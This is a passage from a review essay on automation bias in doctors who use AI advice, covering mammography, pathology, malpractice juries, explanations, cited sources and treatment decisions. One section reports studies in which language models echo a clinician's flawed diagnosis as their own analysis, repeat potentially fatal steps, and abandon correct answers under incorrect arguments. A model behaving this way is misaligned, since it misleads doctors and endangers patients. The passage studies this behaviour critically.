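The studies also measured different things. In the main mammography set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and Dratsch and colleagues reported accuracy on those cases separately. Yu and colleagues reported the average effect of a real system whose predictions were usually close to the truth. A radiologist who often follows the AI gains accuracy when it is right and loses accuracy when it is wrong, so their average can match that of a colleague who ignores it.

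Years of practice are also a poor measure of familiarity with a particular task. The inexperienced mammogram readers averaged 2.8 years of experience, but almost none of it was with mammograms, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). Two of Gaube and colleagues' cases depended on knowing that readers often miss disease behind the heart and at the very top of the lungs. In these cases, whether the advice was good or bad made an especially large difference. Doctors who had learned to check those places could catch the mistake, but more years of other work would not help those who hadn't.

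Experience might matter mainly early on, which would explain why a study of practising radiologists didn't detect an effect. But the mammography results don't fit this explanation well, because readers with 13 months of practice switched almost as often as beginners.

Other evidence is also mixed. Bruun and colleagues found no effect of total years of work on how much weight clinicians gave to advice. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, a preprint from October 2026, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues found that clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians against deliberately misleading advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis, found that junior doctors were less accurate than senior ones when using AI, but only after adjustment for the type of scan. Juniors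 may be just as far behind without AI.

### Counting tumour cells against the clock

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied experts making numerical estimates under time pressure. The participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other laboratory specialist, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if too little of the sample is tumour. Pathologists usually estimate it by eye, and they often disagree considerably.

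The participants first estimated all 20 percentages alone. At least two weeks later, they estimated them again with an AI system's estimate and some explanation on the screen. In each round, they had only 10 seconds for half of the images. The researchers used a real AI system and added no errors. About half of its estimates were very accurate, and the rest were too high or too low to varying degrees.

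Overall, the AI helped. Without time pressure, the average distance from the correct percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points.

Rosbach and colleagues report an average reliance on the AI of 0.51, which they interpret as a moderate anchoring effect. Their measure is a variant of the weight of advice:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The variant always lies between 0 and 1, so researchers don't need to cap it, but it ignores the direction of the change. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI predicts 60%, and two weeks later she estimates 30%. She has moved away from the AI's prediction, so her ordinary weight of advice is −0.5. The variant gives 10/(30 + 10) = 0.25, the same as if she had moved a quarter of the way toward the prediction. Pathologists' estimates vary from one look to the next, so some of the 0.51 would appear even if they had ignored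 the AI.

A second analysis, which accounted for the direction of changes in the estimates, predicted the pathologist's final estimate from their first estimate and the AI's, with weights of 0.55 and 0.44 respectively. This is better evidence that the AI influenced pathologists, but 0.44 probably overstates its influence. The AI's estimate and a pathologist's second look at the image both provide information about the true percentage, so they would tend to agree even if the pathologist never saw the AI's estimate.

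The AI was more accurate than some participants and less accurate than others, so moving about halfway toward its estimate may have been reasonable, and a weight near one half doesn't prove bias. Participants gave the AI's estimate less weight when it was worse than their own, but they still gave it some.

The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one common kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 decisions made with AI (about 7%), a pathologist who had been right without AI switched to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. Another 29 decisions were corrected when the pathologist switched to agree with a right AI estimate. Although the AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average, these switches produced nine more wrong answers than right ones.

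The 7% understates how vulnerable the pathologists were to this error, because it is a share of all decisions. The error was possible only when the pathologist was initially right and the AI was wrong, which was not the case for most decisions. Relative self-reliance (RSR) counts only the decisions where the error was possible, but the article doesn't give the figures needed to calculate it. However, some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, since a pathologist who estimates 26% one day may well estimate 24% two weeks later.

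Time pressure did not change how often pathologists abandoned a correct answer, which happened in 19 of 280 decisions both with and without the countdown. But the measure of reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (P = .017), and the weight on the AI's estimate in the second analysis rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Pathologists' estimates are less consistent when they hurry. That alone would raise the measure of reliance and make a pathologist's first estimate predict the final one less well, so part of the increase may reflect inconsistency rather than greater deference to the AI.

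Rosbach and colleagues also say that time pressure made the errors more severe. In the 19 cases with a countdown, the final estimate was off by 27.8 points on average, compared with 19.4 in the 19 without one. The errors varied so much within each group that a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

Relying more on the AI when time is short may be sensible if the pressure worsens a doctor's own judgment but not the AI's predictions. Without AI, the countdown increased the pathologists' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. With AI, it increased the error only from 11.7 to 12.2 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. But a doctor in a hurry has less time to notice when the AI is wrong. A 10-second timer also doesn't fully reproduce the pressure of a busy laboratory, where cases pile up and pathologists can choose which ones get an extra minute.

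In this study, participants with more experience relied less on the AI. The reliance measure fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-step experience scale, from under 5 years to over 15, or by 0.18 from bottom to top. Only two participants had under 5 years of experience. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that experts who rely less on the AI may also reject good advice.

### Confidence before and after

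Doctors who are confident in an answer have good reason to give other opinions less weight, if they tend to be more accurate when they are more confident. The pathologists' reliance on the AI fell by 0.03 for each extra point of confidence in their unaided estimate, on a five-point scale. This effect was small and at the edge of statistical significance. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced readers were less confident in their own ratings than the other readers were, which may partly explain why they followed so many suggestions.

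Confidence measured after the AI's estimate had the opposite relationship with reliance, which was 0.08 higher for each extra point of confidence. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling confident with the AI makes people rely on it more. But the pathologists rated their confidence when they submitted their final estimate, so agreeing with the AI could equally have made them feel confident. Their average confidence rose from 3.30 without AI to 3.64 with it.

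A rise in confidence is justified if the second opinion is good and based on separate evidence. It is harder to justify when both opinions come from the same image, but Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists counted such evidence twice. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents reading mammograms why they had revised their answers after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they gave mixed reasons, sometimes that the AI had pointed out something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. A resident who becomes more confident without looking again has learned nothing new about the breast and may be less likely to ask a senior colleague.

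It is unclear whether a doctor can take low confidence as a sign that she has been misled. Physicians in both groups of the chest X-ray experiment were less confident when their diagnosis was wrong, but participants in the small autism study by Leroy and colleagues were not.

### The fear of being sued

Doctors may also follow an AI system because they fear the consequences of overruling it. The Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research with mock juries. The article's figures match those of an experiment that Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025.

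Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists facing lawsuits. One had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and the other had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly varied what participants read about AI and asked whether the radiologist was liable.

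| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case. The share of participants who sided with the patient was 17 percentage points higher when the AI had found the bleed than when the case didn't mention AI. In the chest case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. The share was lower when participants also read about the AI's error rate, perhaps because people otherwise assume such systems are nearly always right.

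A later experiment by the same group, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, gave 282 participants another version of a malpractice case and varied how many times the radiologist had reviewed the scan. Nearly 75% found against a radiologist who had reviewed it once, and 53% against one who had reviewed it twice and still missed the problem.

Both of the original cases involved a missed abnormality, so they don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for a harmful procedure. But the experiment does give radiologists a reason never to dismiss an AI's warning. A radiologist who thinks a flag is false risks little by ordering another scan, but could be sued if she ignores the flag. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about such "defensive medicine", which would mean more follow-up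 tests, higher costs and more anxious patients.

This pressure could change what doctors do without changing what they believe. A radiologist might put the chance of a brain bleed at 2% before and after seeing the flag, and order the scan only because the flag is now in the record. Weight of advice would be 0 even though the AI had changed the patient's care.

None of these experiments measured defensive medicine among clinicians, because the participants were lay people judging doctors. Bernstein raises it as a concern, but his group deliberately recruited no radiologists. Real courts have also set few precedents. The closest evidence from clinicians is about scrutiny in general. Brewer and colleagues found that family doctors were just as swayed by an irrelevant number when they expected their answers to be reviewed as when they did not.

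An experiment could measure the effect of legal pressure by telling a randomly chosen half of the clinicians that the AI's output will stay in the patient's record, where a lawyer could find it. It would need to record both their probability estimates and the tests they order, since fear of a lawsuit might affect only the tests. The law may also change. Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for legislation to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such a law would do little to protect a radiologist who overruled a correct AI, the situation in which the mock jurors were harshest.

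## How the prediction is presented and explained

A hospital has some choice over what its doctors see alongside a prediction. It could show the prediction alone, or add a heatmap of the image regions that most influenced the software, a paragraph of reasons, a list of sources or a percentage.

### What an explanation can change

An explanation can help by showing a doctor whether a prediction rests on a bad reason. When software reports pneumonia, she has grounds to disregard the prediction if the heatmap highlights the patient's pacemaker, and to accept it if the heatmap highlights a cloudy patch she had overlooked.

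A plausible explanation can also do harm by making a wrong prediction more convincing. *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?* (2023) warns that superficially convincing explanations can worsen automation bias.

The simple model used earlier had one switching rate for all predictions. To tell these effects apart, we need separate rates for right and wrong predictions. An explanation that exposes bad reasons lowers the rate for wrong predictions. An explanation that only persuades raises both rates, and if it raises them in the same proportion, the break-even point does not change.

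Researchers can tell which has happened only if they assign explanations at random, include both right and wrong predictions, and report the results for each separately. Jabbour and colleagues did this and found that image explanations made no detectable difference to the harm from a biased model.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) had 116 clinicians diagnose images of skin lesions without AI, then with an AI diagnosis, and then with both a diagnosis and an explanation. The explanations increased trust and confidence. Because more trust is helpful when the AI is right but dangerous when it is wrong, measuring trust doesn't show whether explanations improve clinicians' judgments.

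### Arrows on an X-ray

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) reused the chest X-rays from their earlier experiment on good and bad advice, but this time all the advice was correct. 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each reviewed eight patient cases with a suggested diagnosis. For a random half of the cases, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis.

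The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the internal and emergency physicians (P = .042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists, though the radiologists' gain could have been due to chance. The researchers conclude that physicians without radiology training benefit more, but the two gains are close, and the main analysis didn't test whether the difference between them could be due to chance. On the hardest X-ray, the arrows seemed to help radiologists considerably.

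Participants in this experiment said whether they accepted the suggested diagnosis, which was always right, so their accuracy measured only how often they agreed with the advice. Arrows that made physicians accept any advice would have produced the same result as arrows that helped them see the disease. Gaube and colleagues deliberately left out wrong advice because they worried that one or two mistakes in eight cases would make participants dismiss the adviser altogether. A senior radiologist drew the arrows, so they pointed to the right place, which a real system's arrows might not.

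### Written explanations of skin images

The clearest evidence that explanations can persuade people without informing them comes mostly from people with no medical training. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), describes the research, which was published in *Nature Medicine* on August 4, 2026, as "Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people". An earlier preprint, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gives the details.

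In the first of two experiments, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 skin images showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole, both with and without an AI prediction. The AI classified 10 of the 12 images correctly. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see its prediction with a confidence score alone or with one of three explanations: a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images.

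The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last column applies the break-even formula from earlier.

| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | 63% |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | 62% |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | 61% |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | 61% |

The written explanation increased both the gain and the loss by about half, so the break-even point hardly moved. We would expect this if the text made people follow the AI more without helping them tell when it was right. Because the AI was right 83% of the time, following it more still helped these participants on average. Their accuracy rose by 7.7 points with written explanations and 4.8 with the confidence score alone. If the AI had been right only half the time, the written explanations would have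 lowered accuracy the most.

The text was unlikely to expose a bad reason for a prediction, because a separate image classifier made the prediction and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for whatever answer the classifier had given. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V supported that diagnosis by writing that the two halves of the mole didn't match. Even explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor readily persuaded lay people.

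The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians, with six years of experience on average, a much harder task: naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and this rose by 21.5 percentage points with it. Columbia DBMI calls expertise a "firewall", and the physicians' accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong.

That description may be too generous. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time has very little accuracy to lose. If these physicians couldn't tell right predictions from wrong ones, a gain of 21.5 points from an AI that is right on 80% of the images would imply that they switched to its answer about 31% of the time. Wrong predictions would then lower their accuracy by 0.115 × 31, or about 4 points. The experiment could easily have missed a loss that small, so it can't show that physicians would stay as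 accurate when the AI is wrong about skin conditions they usually diagnose correctly.

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. After adjustment, the share of "deferential" participants, meaning those who were right only on images the AI got right, was about 7 percentage points higher among students. But this label partly measures knowledge, because a physician who ignored the AI and got 11.5% of images right would miss both of two images 78% of the time and could be counted as deferential.

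Physicians gained 17.7 points with written explanations and 25.8 with only the prediction and confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant, as DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, from MIT's news office, reports the result as clinicians doing best without an explanation. Written explanations seemed to help physicians judge whether their own answers were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI.

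### Sources that seem to support an answer

Doctors who use a language model are more likely to see cited sources than a heatmap. In an August 2026 preprint, Chanda and colleagues studied how doctors use these sources. They built CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and gives the most relevant passages to a language model to answer from. The version they tested with physicians used Llama-4 Scout, a model that hospitals can run on their own computers.

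The 46 participants, physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited. After rating whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, they kept or changed their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. Their relative AI reliance (RAIR) was 64.3%, and their relative self-reliance (RSR) was almost the same.

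Both measures depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

| | No passage judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer (RAIR) | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer (RSR) | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

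A physician who sees apparent support for an answer has a reason to switch to it. But the support may not be real, since a passage can be about the right disease and drug without settling the question. If she can't tell the difference, she will switch more often to both right and wrong answers, which raises RAIR and lowers RSR. When physicians saw support, they switched to right answers 77% of the time and to wrong ones 65% of the time, so they hardly distinguished between them.

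A passage that seemed supportive was a useful but imperfect clue that CORA was right, so physicians weren't necessarily foolish to be swayed by it. Among the disagreements in which either the physician or CORA was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 (84%) when a passage seemed supportive and in 50 of 75 (67%) when none did. The published counts also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). Physicians would have been more accurate if they had always taken its answer. They lost more by keeping 61 wrong answers when CORA was right than by dropping 17 right answers when it was wrong.

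We also can't conclude that the citations caused the switching, because Chanda and colleagues didn't assign them at random. Every answer came with passages, and the physicians decided which were supportive after reading the answer. A physician who already found CORA's answer plausible might be more likely both to see support for it and to switch. One who knew the subject well might notice that the passage didn't adequately support CORA's answer and keep her own. The researchers told physicians to rate support regardless of whether they thought the answer was right, but people can't always do that.

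The 35% is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 17% to 53%. No group answered twice without CORA, so some changes may have come from physicians simply reconsidering their answers. In 6 of the 23 cases where physicians abandoned a right answer, CORA had agreed with that answer.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the mere presence of citations persuades people. Chanda and colleagues cite a study by Ding and colleagues in which citations increased people's stated trust in a language model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. The participants were not experts, and they reported their trust rather than making medical decisions. To test this effect properly in physicians, researchers would have to pair right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, only match its topic, or contradict it, and include some answers without citations.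 Doctors in a clinic may also check sources less carefully than physicians who had to rate every passage before they could continue.

### Showing the model's searches

Some language models can use tools to search the literature, run a medical calculator or examine part of an image more closely before answering, and can show the user each step. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3 model with and without these tools. Three US physicians assessed answers to 315 cases, taken from sources such as licensing and specialty board exams. Both versions displayed step-by-step reasoning, so the study tested the effect of visible tool use, not the effect of showing reasoning.

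One case shows how such steps could help. A woman with poorly controlled asthma has a dangerously fast heartbeat. The usual first drug is adenosine, which can close the airways of someone with asthma. The version without tools recommended it, but the version with tools looked up a guideline, found the warning and recommended verapamil instead. A doctor reading the steps could see why it recommended verapamil and check the guideline herself.

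The physicians preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 84% of cases. They also ranked the final answers from both versions and GPT-4o by how willing they would be to adopt them. Yan and colleagues counted ranking a wrong answer first as overreliance and ranking a right answer second or third as rejection.

| | With tools | Without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers ranked first | 23.9% | 27.4% |
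| Right answers not ranked first | 4.6% | 52.9% |

The large apparent improvement in the second row depends on the ranking. If both versions correctly recommend verapamil, a physician can rank only one of them first, and the other counts as rejected even if she would have been willing to follow it. The physicians usually preferred the version with tools, so most of these rejections would fall on the version without them. The difference in the first row is small enough to be chance.

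These figures also measure stated trust. The physicians didn't give their own answers first, so the figures don't show whether either version would have changed a decision. Physicians could also have preferred the version with tools because its answers were better, not just because they looked better supported. It was right in 34.9% of cases, compared with about 22% for the version without tools, as implied by the published figures.

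### When the model already knows what the doctor thinks

An image classifier gives the same output whatever the radiologist thinks, but a language model's answer may depend on the opinion of the doctor using it. If a doctor describes a patient's symptoms and adds "I suspect pneumonia, what do you think?", the reply may reflect her suspicion as well as the symptoms. If it names pneumonia, she may take this as a second opinion even when it partly repeats her own.

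Telling a model the clinician's view first can make its agreement much weaker evidence, even if its reply is sensible. Suppose a clinician puts the chance of pneumonia at 50%. Suppose also that if she doesn't tell the model her view, it names pneumonia first for 80% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. That reply has a likelihood ratio of 8 and should raise her estimate to 89%. If she does tell the model her view, suppose it names pneumonia first for 95% of patients who have it and 60% of those who don't. The same reply then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and should raise her estimate only to 61%.

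*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, March 2026) measured how far models shift in this way. In simulations, the researchers tested 21 variants of eight language models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, running each case 20 times. The models received either the case alone or the case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. They were instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

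The models still converged on the clinician's list. They shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician in 65.8% of runs without seeing the list and in 93.5% after seeing it. For recommended next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. When the researchers also gave GPT-4o the lists that real clinicians had entered in an earlier study, the overlap in diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

When the clinician's list came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gain must come from copying the list. When a flawed list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop varied widely between models. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

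The flawed lists also contained next steps that could injure or kill the patient. On average across models, 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps reappeared in at least one of the 20 runs, though only 5.3% did so in more than half of them. Lopez and colleagues distinguish this from flattery, which a doctor can notice, because the model presents her suggestion as its own analysis, with no sign that it came from her.

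In a further test, the researchers argued with the models about the final diagnosis. They measured how often a model that was wrong switched its diagnosis after a correct argument, and how often a model that was right switched after an incorrect one. With the model as the one taking advice, the first rate corresponds to RAIR and the second to one minus RSR. GPT-4o switched after 100% of the correct arguments and 97% of the plausible incorrect ones, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the doctor was right. GPT-5 with extended reasoning switched after about 27% of the correct arguments and 6% of the incorrect ones. It switched much less often, but when it did, that was better evidence that the doctor was right.

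A clinician's reasons for a wrong diagnosis could mislead the models, much as reasons mislead people. GPT-5 without extended reasoning dropped a correct diagnosis 16.5% of the time when the clinician only asserted a wrong one, and 45.7% of the time when the clinician gave reasons for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, dropping a correct diagnosis 73.9% of the time after a bare assertion and 42.9% of the time after an argument with reasons. A doctor can't assume that another model, or the same company's next one, will respond the same way.

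When the researchers added a sentence in which the clinician admitted being unsure, three models recovered most or all of the accuracy they had lost to flawed input, and still benefited from expert input. Asking the model before telling it anything would avoid the problem altogether. A doctor can do this and still follow Xu and colleagues' advice to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, if she writes hers down and doesn't show it to the model.

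No doctors took part in these simulations, so they show that the model's reply shifts toward the doctor's view, but not how much the reply then changes the doctor's judgment. When a language model repeats a doctor's suspicion, the doctor could easily count it twice, as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did with evidence from the same X-ray.

### Probabilities, categories and confidence scores

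The simplest explanation a system can give is its level of confidence in the prediction. If that probability were well calibrated, a doctor could use it to decide when to rely on the prediction and when to rely on her own judgment. Xu and colleagues suggest showing lay users the AI's uncertainty in each case, and Xu told Columbia DBMI that good health AI should sometimes warn users not to "rely heavily on this answer".

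Their experiments can't show whether displaying a confidence score helps, because no group saw the AI's answer without one. Participants in the simplest condition saw a score when their results dropped 14.6 points after wrong predictions, although news reports attribute the drop to the answer alone. The participants may have ignored low scores, or the AI may have given its wrong predictions high scores.

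In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists saw the AI's probability for each finding, and its uncertain predictions made them less accurate.

A category is quicker to read than a probability but hides how close the case was to the threshold. If software flags every finding with a probability of at least 60%, it treats 61% like 99% and 59% like 1%. If the flagged findings have an average probability of 85%, a doctor who knows only that average will overestimate the probability of a 61% finding by 24 points. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists marked findings much more often when the software's probability was just above its 60% threshold than when it was just below.

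The vets never saw percentages, so that doesn't show that percentages would have been better. A percentage might have produced a smaller jump at 60% and more confusion elsewhere. To find out, a study would have to show the same predictions to randomly chosen groups of clinicians as a percentage, as a category, or with no indication of confidence, and report the results separately for right and wrong predictions. Software can also state the same survival benefit in absolute or relative terms.

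## From changed estimates to treatment, and what outcomes teach

A survival prediction can be absolute, such as "18 to 24 months", or relative, such as "a poor prognosis compared with your other patients". In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) showed cancer doctors both kinds of prediction. They also asked what the doctors would do for each patient, which matters more to the patient than the estimate.

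### Better estimates, same decisions

The 51 oncologists each read descriptions of three patients with advanced lung cancer. They estimated each patient's life expectancy in months. They said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care, which treats symptoms and supports people with serious illness, and whether they would discuss advance care planning, meaning the treatment a patient would want if she became too ill to decide. They then read a one-sentence prediction from an invented algorithm and answered again. Each oncologist saw an absolute prediction for one patient, a relative prediction for another and both for the third, in random order.

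Parikh and colleagues counted an estimate as accurate if it was within 33% of a benchmark. They took the benchmark from a published lung cancer index and updated it after consulting five oncologists.

| What the oncologists saw | Accurate estimates | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 54.9% | |
| Relative prediction | 56.8% | +2.0 (−11.1 to 15.0) |
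| Absolute prediction | 82.3% | +27.4 (16.8 to 38.1) |
| Both | 88.2% | +33.4 (23.9 to 42.8) |
| All predictions together | 75.8% | +20.9 (13.9 to 27.9) |

These gains are weak evidence of how a real algorithm would affect accuracy, because the researchers built the absolute predictions around the benchmark. For a patient with a benchmark of 21 months, the prediction was 18 to 24 months, and any answer from about 14 to 28 months counted as accurate. An oncologist who copied any number from the prediction would therefore be scored as accurate. Oncologists moved toward the prediction in this experiment, but they might have moved just as readily toward a wrong one.

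The scoring also favoured absolute predictions, because the task was to name a number of months, which a relative prediction doesn't give. A relative prediction might still help a busy oncologist decide which patients to talk to first, but the experiment didn't test this. The relative predictions also serve as a rough control, because oncologists who saw them answered twice too and barely improved, so a second look at the case can't explain much of the gain from absolute predictions.

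The oncologists' decisions hardly changed after they saw a prediction. Beforehand, they recommended palliative care in 69.9% of their 153 answers and care planning in 81.7%. Afterwards, they changed one answer about palliative care (0.7%) and two about care planning (1.3%).

Guidelines recommend both steps for all three patients, however long they are likely to live, so by that standard a more accurate survival estimate gave the oncologists no reason to change their recommendations. But they did seem to consider survival, since they recommended palliative care for 94.1% of patients with a poor prognosis and 43.1% of those with a good one. Most of the missing referrals were therefore for patients with a good prognosis, and learning that such a patient will probably live for 30 to 40 months doesn't make a referral seem more urgent. The oncologists had also just answered the same yes-or-no questions,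 which may have made them reluctant to change their answers.

A simple model of treatment decisions explains why a large shift in an estimate can leave care unchanged. Suppose a treatment does an amount of good B to a patient who has the disease and an amount of harm H to one who doesn't. If p is the probability of disease, treating is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

or, rearranged, when

p > H / (B + H)

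If antibiotics do nine times as much good to a patient with pneumonia as harm to one without it, the threshold for giving them is 10%. A doctor whose estimate rises from 20% to 40% gives antibiotics either way, but a rise from 8% to 12% changes her decision. The irrelevant numbers in Brewer's experiment didn't change family doctors' treatment plans, perhaps because the shifts in the doctors' estimates didn't cross a treatment threshold.

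### Advice that changed what doctors would do

Doctors are more likely to change a decision when the advice is about the decision itself. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023), 50 US physicians watched a video of an actor with chest pain and answered four multiple-choice questions about the urgency of the case, the risk and the treatment. They could look things up, but not with a language model. They then got advice from GPT-4 and could revise their answers. For two questions the researchers had prepared GPT-4's response, and for the other two the physicians asked GPT-4 their own questions.

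The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to see a white man as the patient and half to see a Black woman, because an earlier study with the same videos had found bias.

| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

In both groups, the average physician gained about 0.7 of a question out of four. The gap between the groups hardly changed, so GPT-4's advice neither created nor removed it. But with 25 physicians in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect on bias. The researchers couldn't explain why physicians did better with the Black patient, the opposite of the earlier finding.

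Physicians were randomly assigned to a patient, and all of them got the advice, so some of the gain could have come from reconsidering the questions, although a gain of 17 or 18 points from that alone seems unlikely. The study is a preprint about one case, and averages don't show how many physicians gave up a correct answer. Still, these physicians had much more room to improve than the oncologists in Parikh's study. GPT-4 could also tell them which option to choose, while the oncologists got a survival estimate and had to work out what to do with it.

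In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) studied the decision whether to order another test, which falls between these extremes. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. It can be hard to see on an X-ray and can kill a patient if doctors miss it. A computed tomography (CT) scan shows whether a patient has one, but it costs more, takes longer and uses more radiation than an X-ray.

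The researchers showed 20 chest X-rays to 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments. Ten of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, five of them obvious and five subtle. For each X-ray, the doctors first said whether they saw a pneumothorax. They then saw the output of a commercial AI system, which drew a box around any pneumothorax it found, and said whether they would order a CT scan.

| X-rays | Would order CT before AI | Would order CT after AI |
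|---|---|---|
| Obvious pneumothorax | 2.2% | 30.0% |
| Subtle pneumothorax | 15.8% | 51.1% |
| No pneumothorax | 7.1% | 12.8% |
| All | 8.1% | 26.7% |

With AI, the doctors chose more CT scans, mostly for patients who had a pneumothorax. Cırıl and colleagues had expected AI to reduce scanning, and 80.5% of the doctors said it could reduce unnecessary scans. The researchers conclude that the AI redirected CT use rather than reducing it.

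Much of that increase probably comes from the answers doctors could choose. The first question offered three: "yes", "no", and "not sure, I would order a CT". A doctor who saw a pneumothorax and also wanted a scan could only answer "yes", which counted as not ordering one. After the AI's output, every doctor could choose a scan. The published counts imply that, among patients with a pneumothorax, 541 of the 777 answers that switched to a CT came from doctors who had already diagnosed it. Many of these doctors may have wanted a scan before they saw the AI's output.

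The answers from doctors who had missed a subtle pneumothorax are better evidence. They had answered "no" 339 times, and after the AI marked the pneumothorax, they chose a CT in 211 of those cases (62%). Some would have done so anyway, since 8% of answers changed to a CT on X-rays without a pneumothorax, where the AI marked nothing.

The answers were also contradictory in 30.2% of cases. A doctor might say she saw a pneumothorax, which counted as not ordering a scan, and then say the AI had made her drop the scan. Without these answers, the overall increase was only from 11.5% to 16.7%, and there was no detectable increase for patients without a pneumothorax.

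The experiment also can't show how many needless scans an AI system would cause, because the researchers used only X-rays that the AI had read correctly. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 emergency X-rays show a pneumothorax and the AI wrongly marks 5% of the rest. It would raise about 50 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones. If doctors ordered scans for half of the marked X-rays, most of the extra scans would go to patients without a pneumothorax.

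### Unsafe doses in intensive care

An AI system can also recommend a treatment that would injure the patient. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would notice. 38 intensive-care doctors each worked alone in a simulated ward in London, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI system, could revise her own, and said whether she would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

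The AI's recommendation was safe for four patients and unsafe for two. In one unsafe case, the AI recommended much more noradrenaline for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure.

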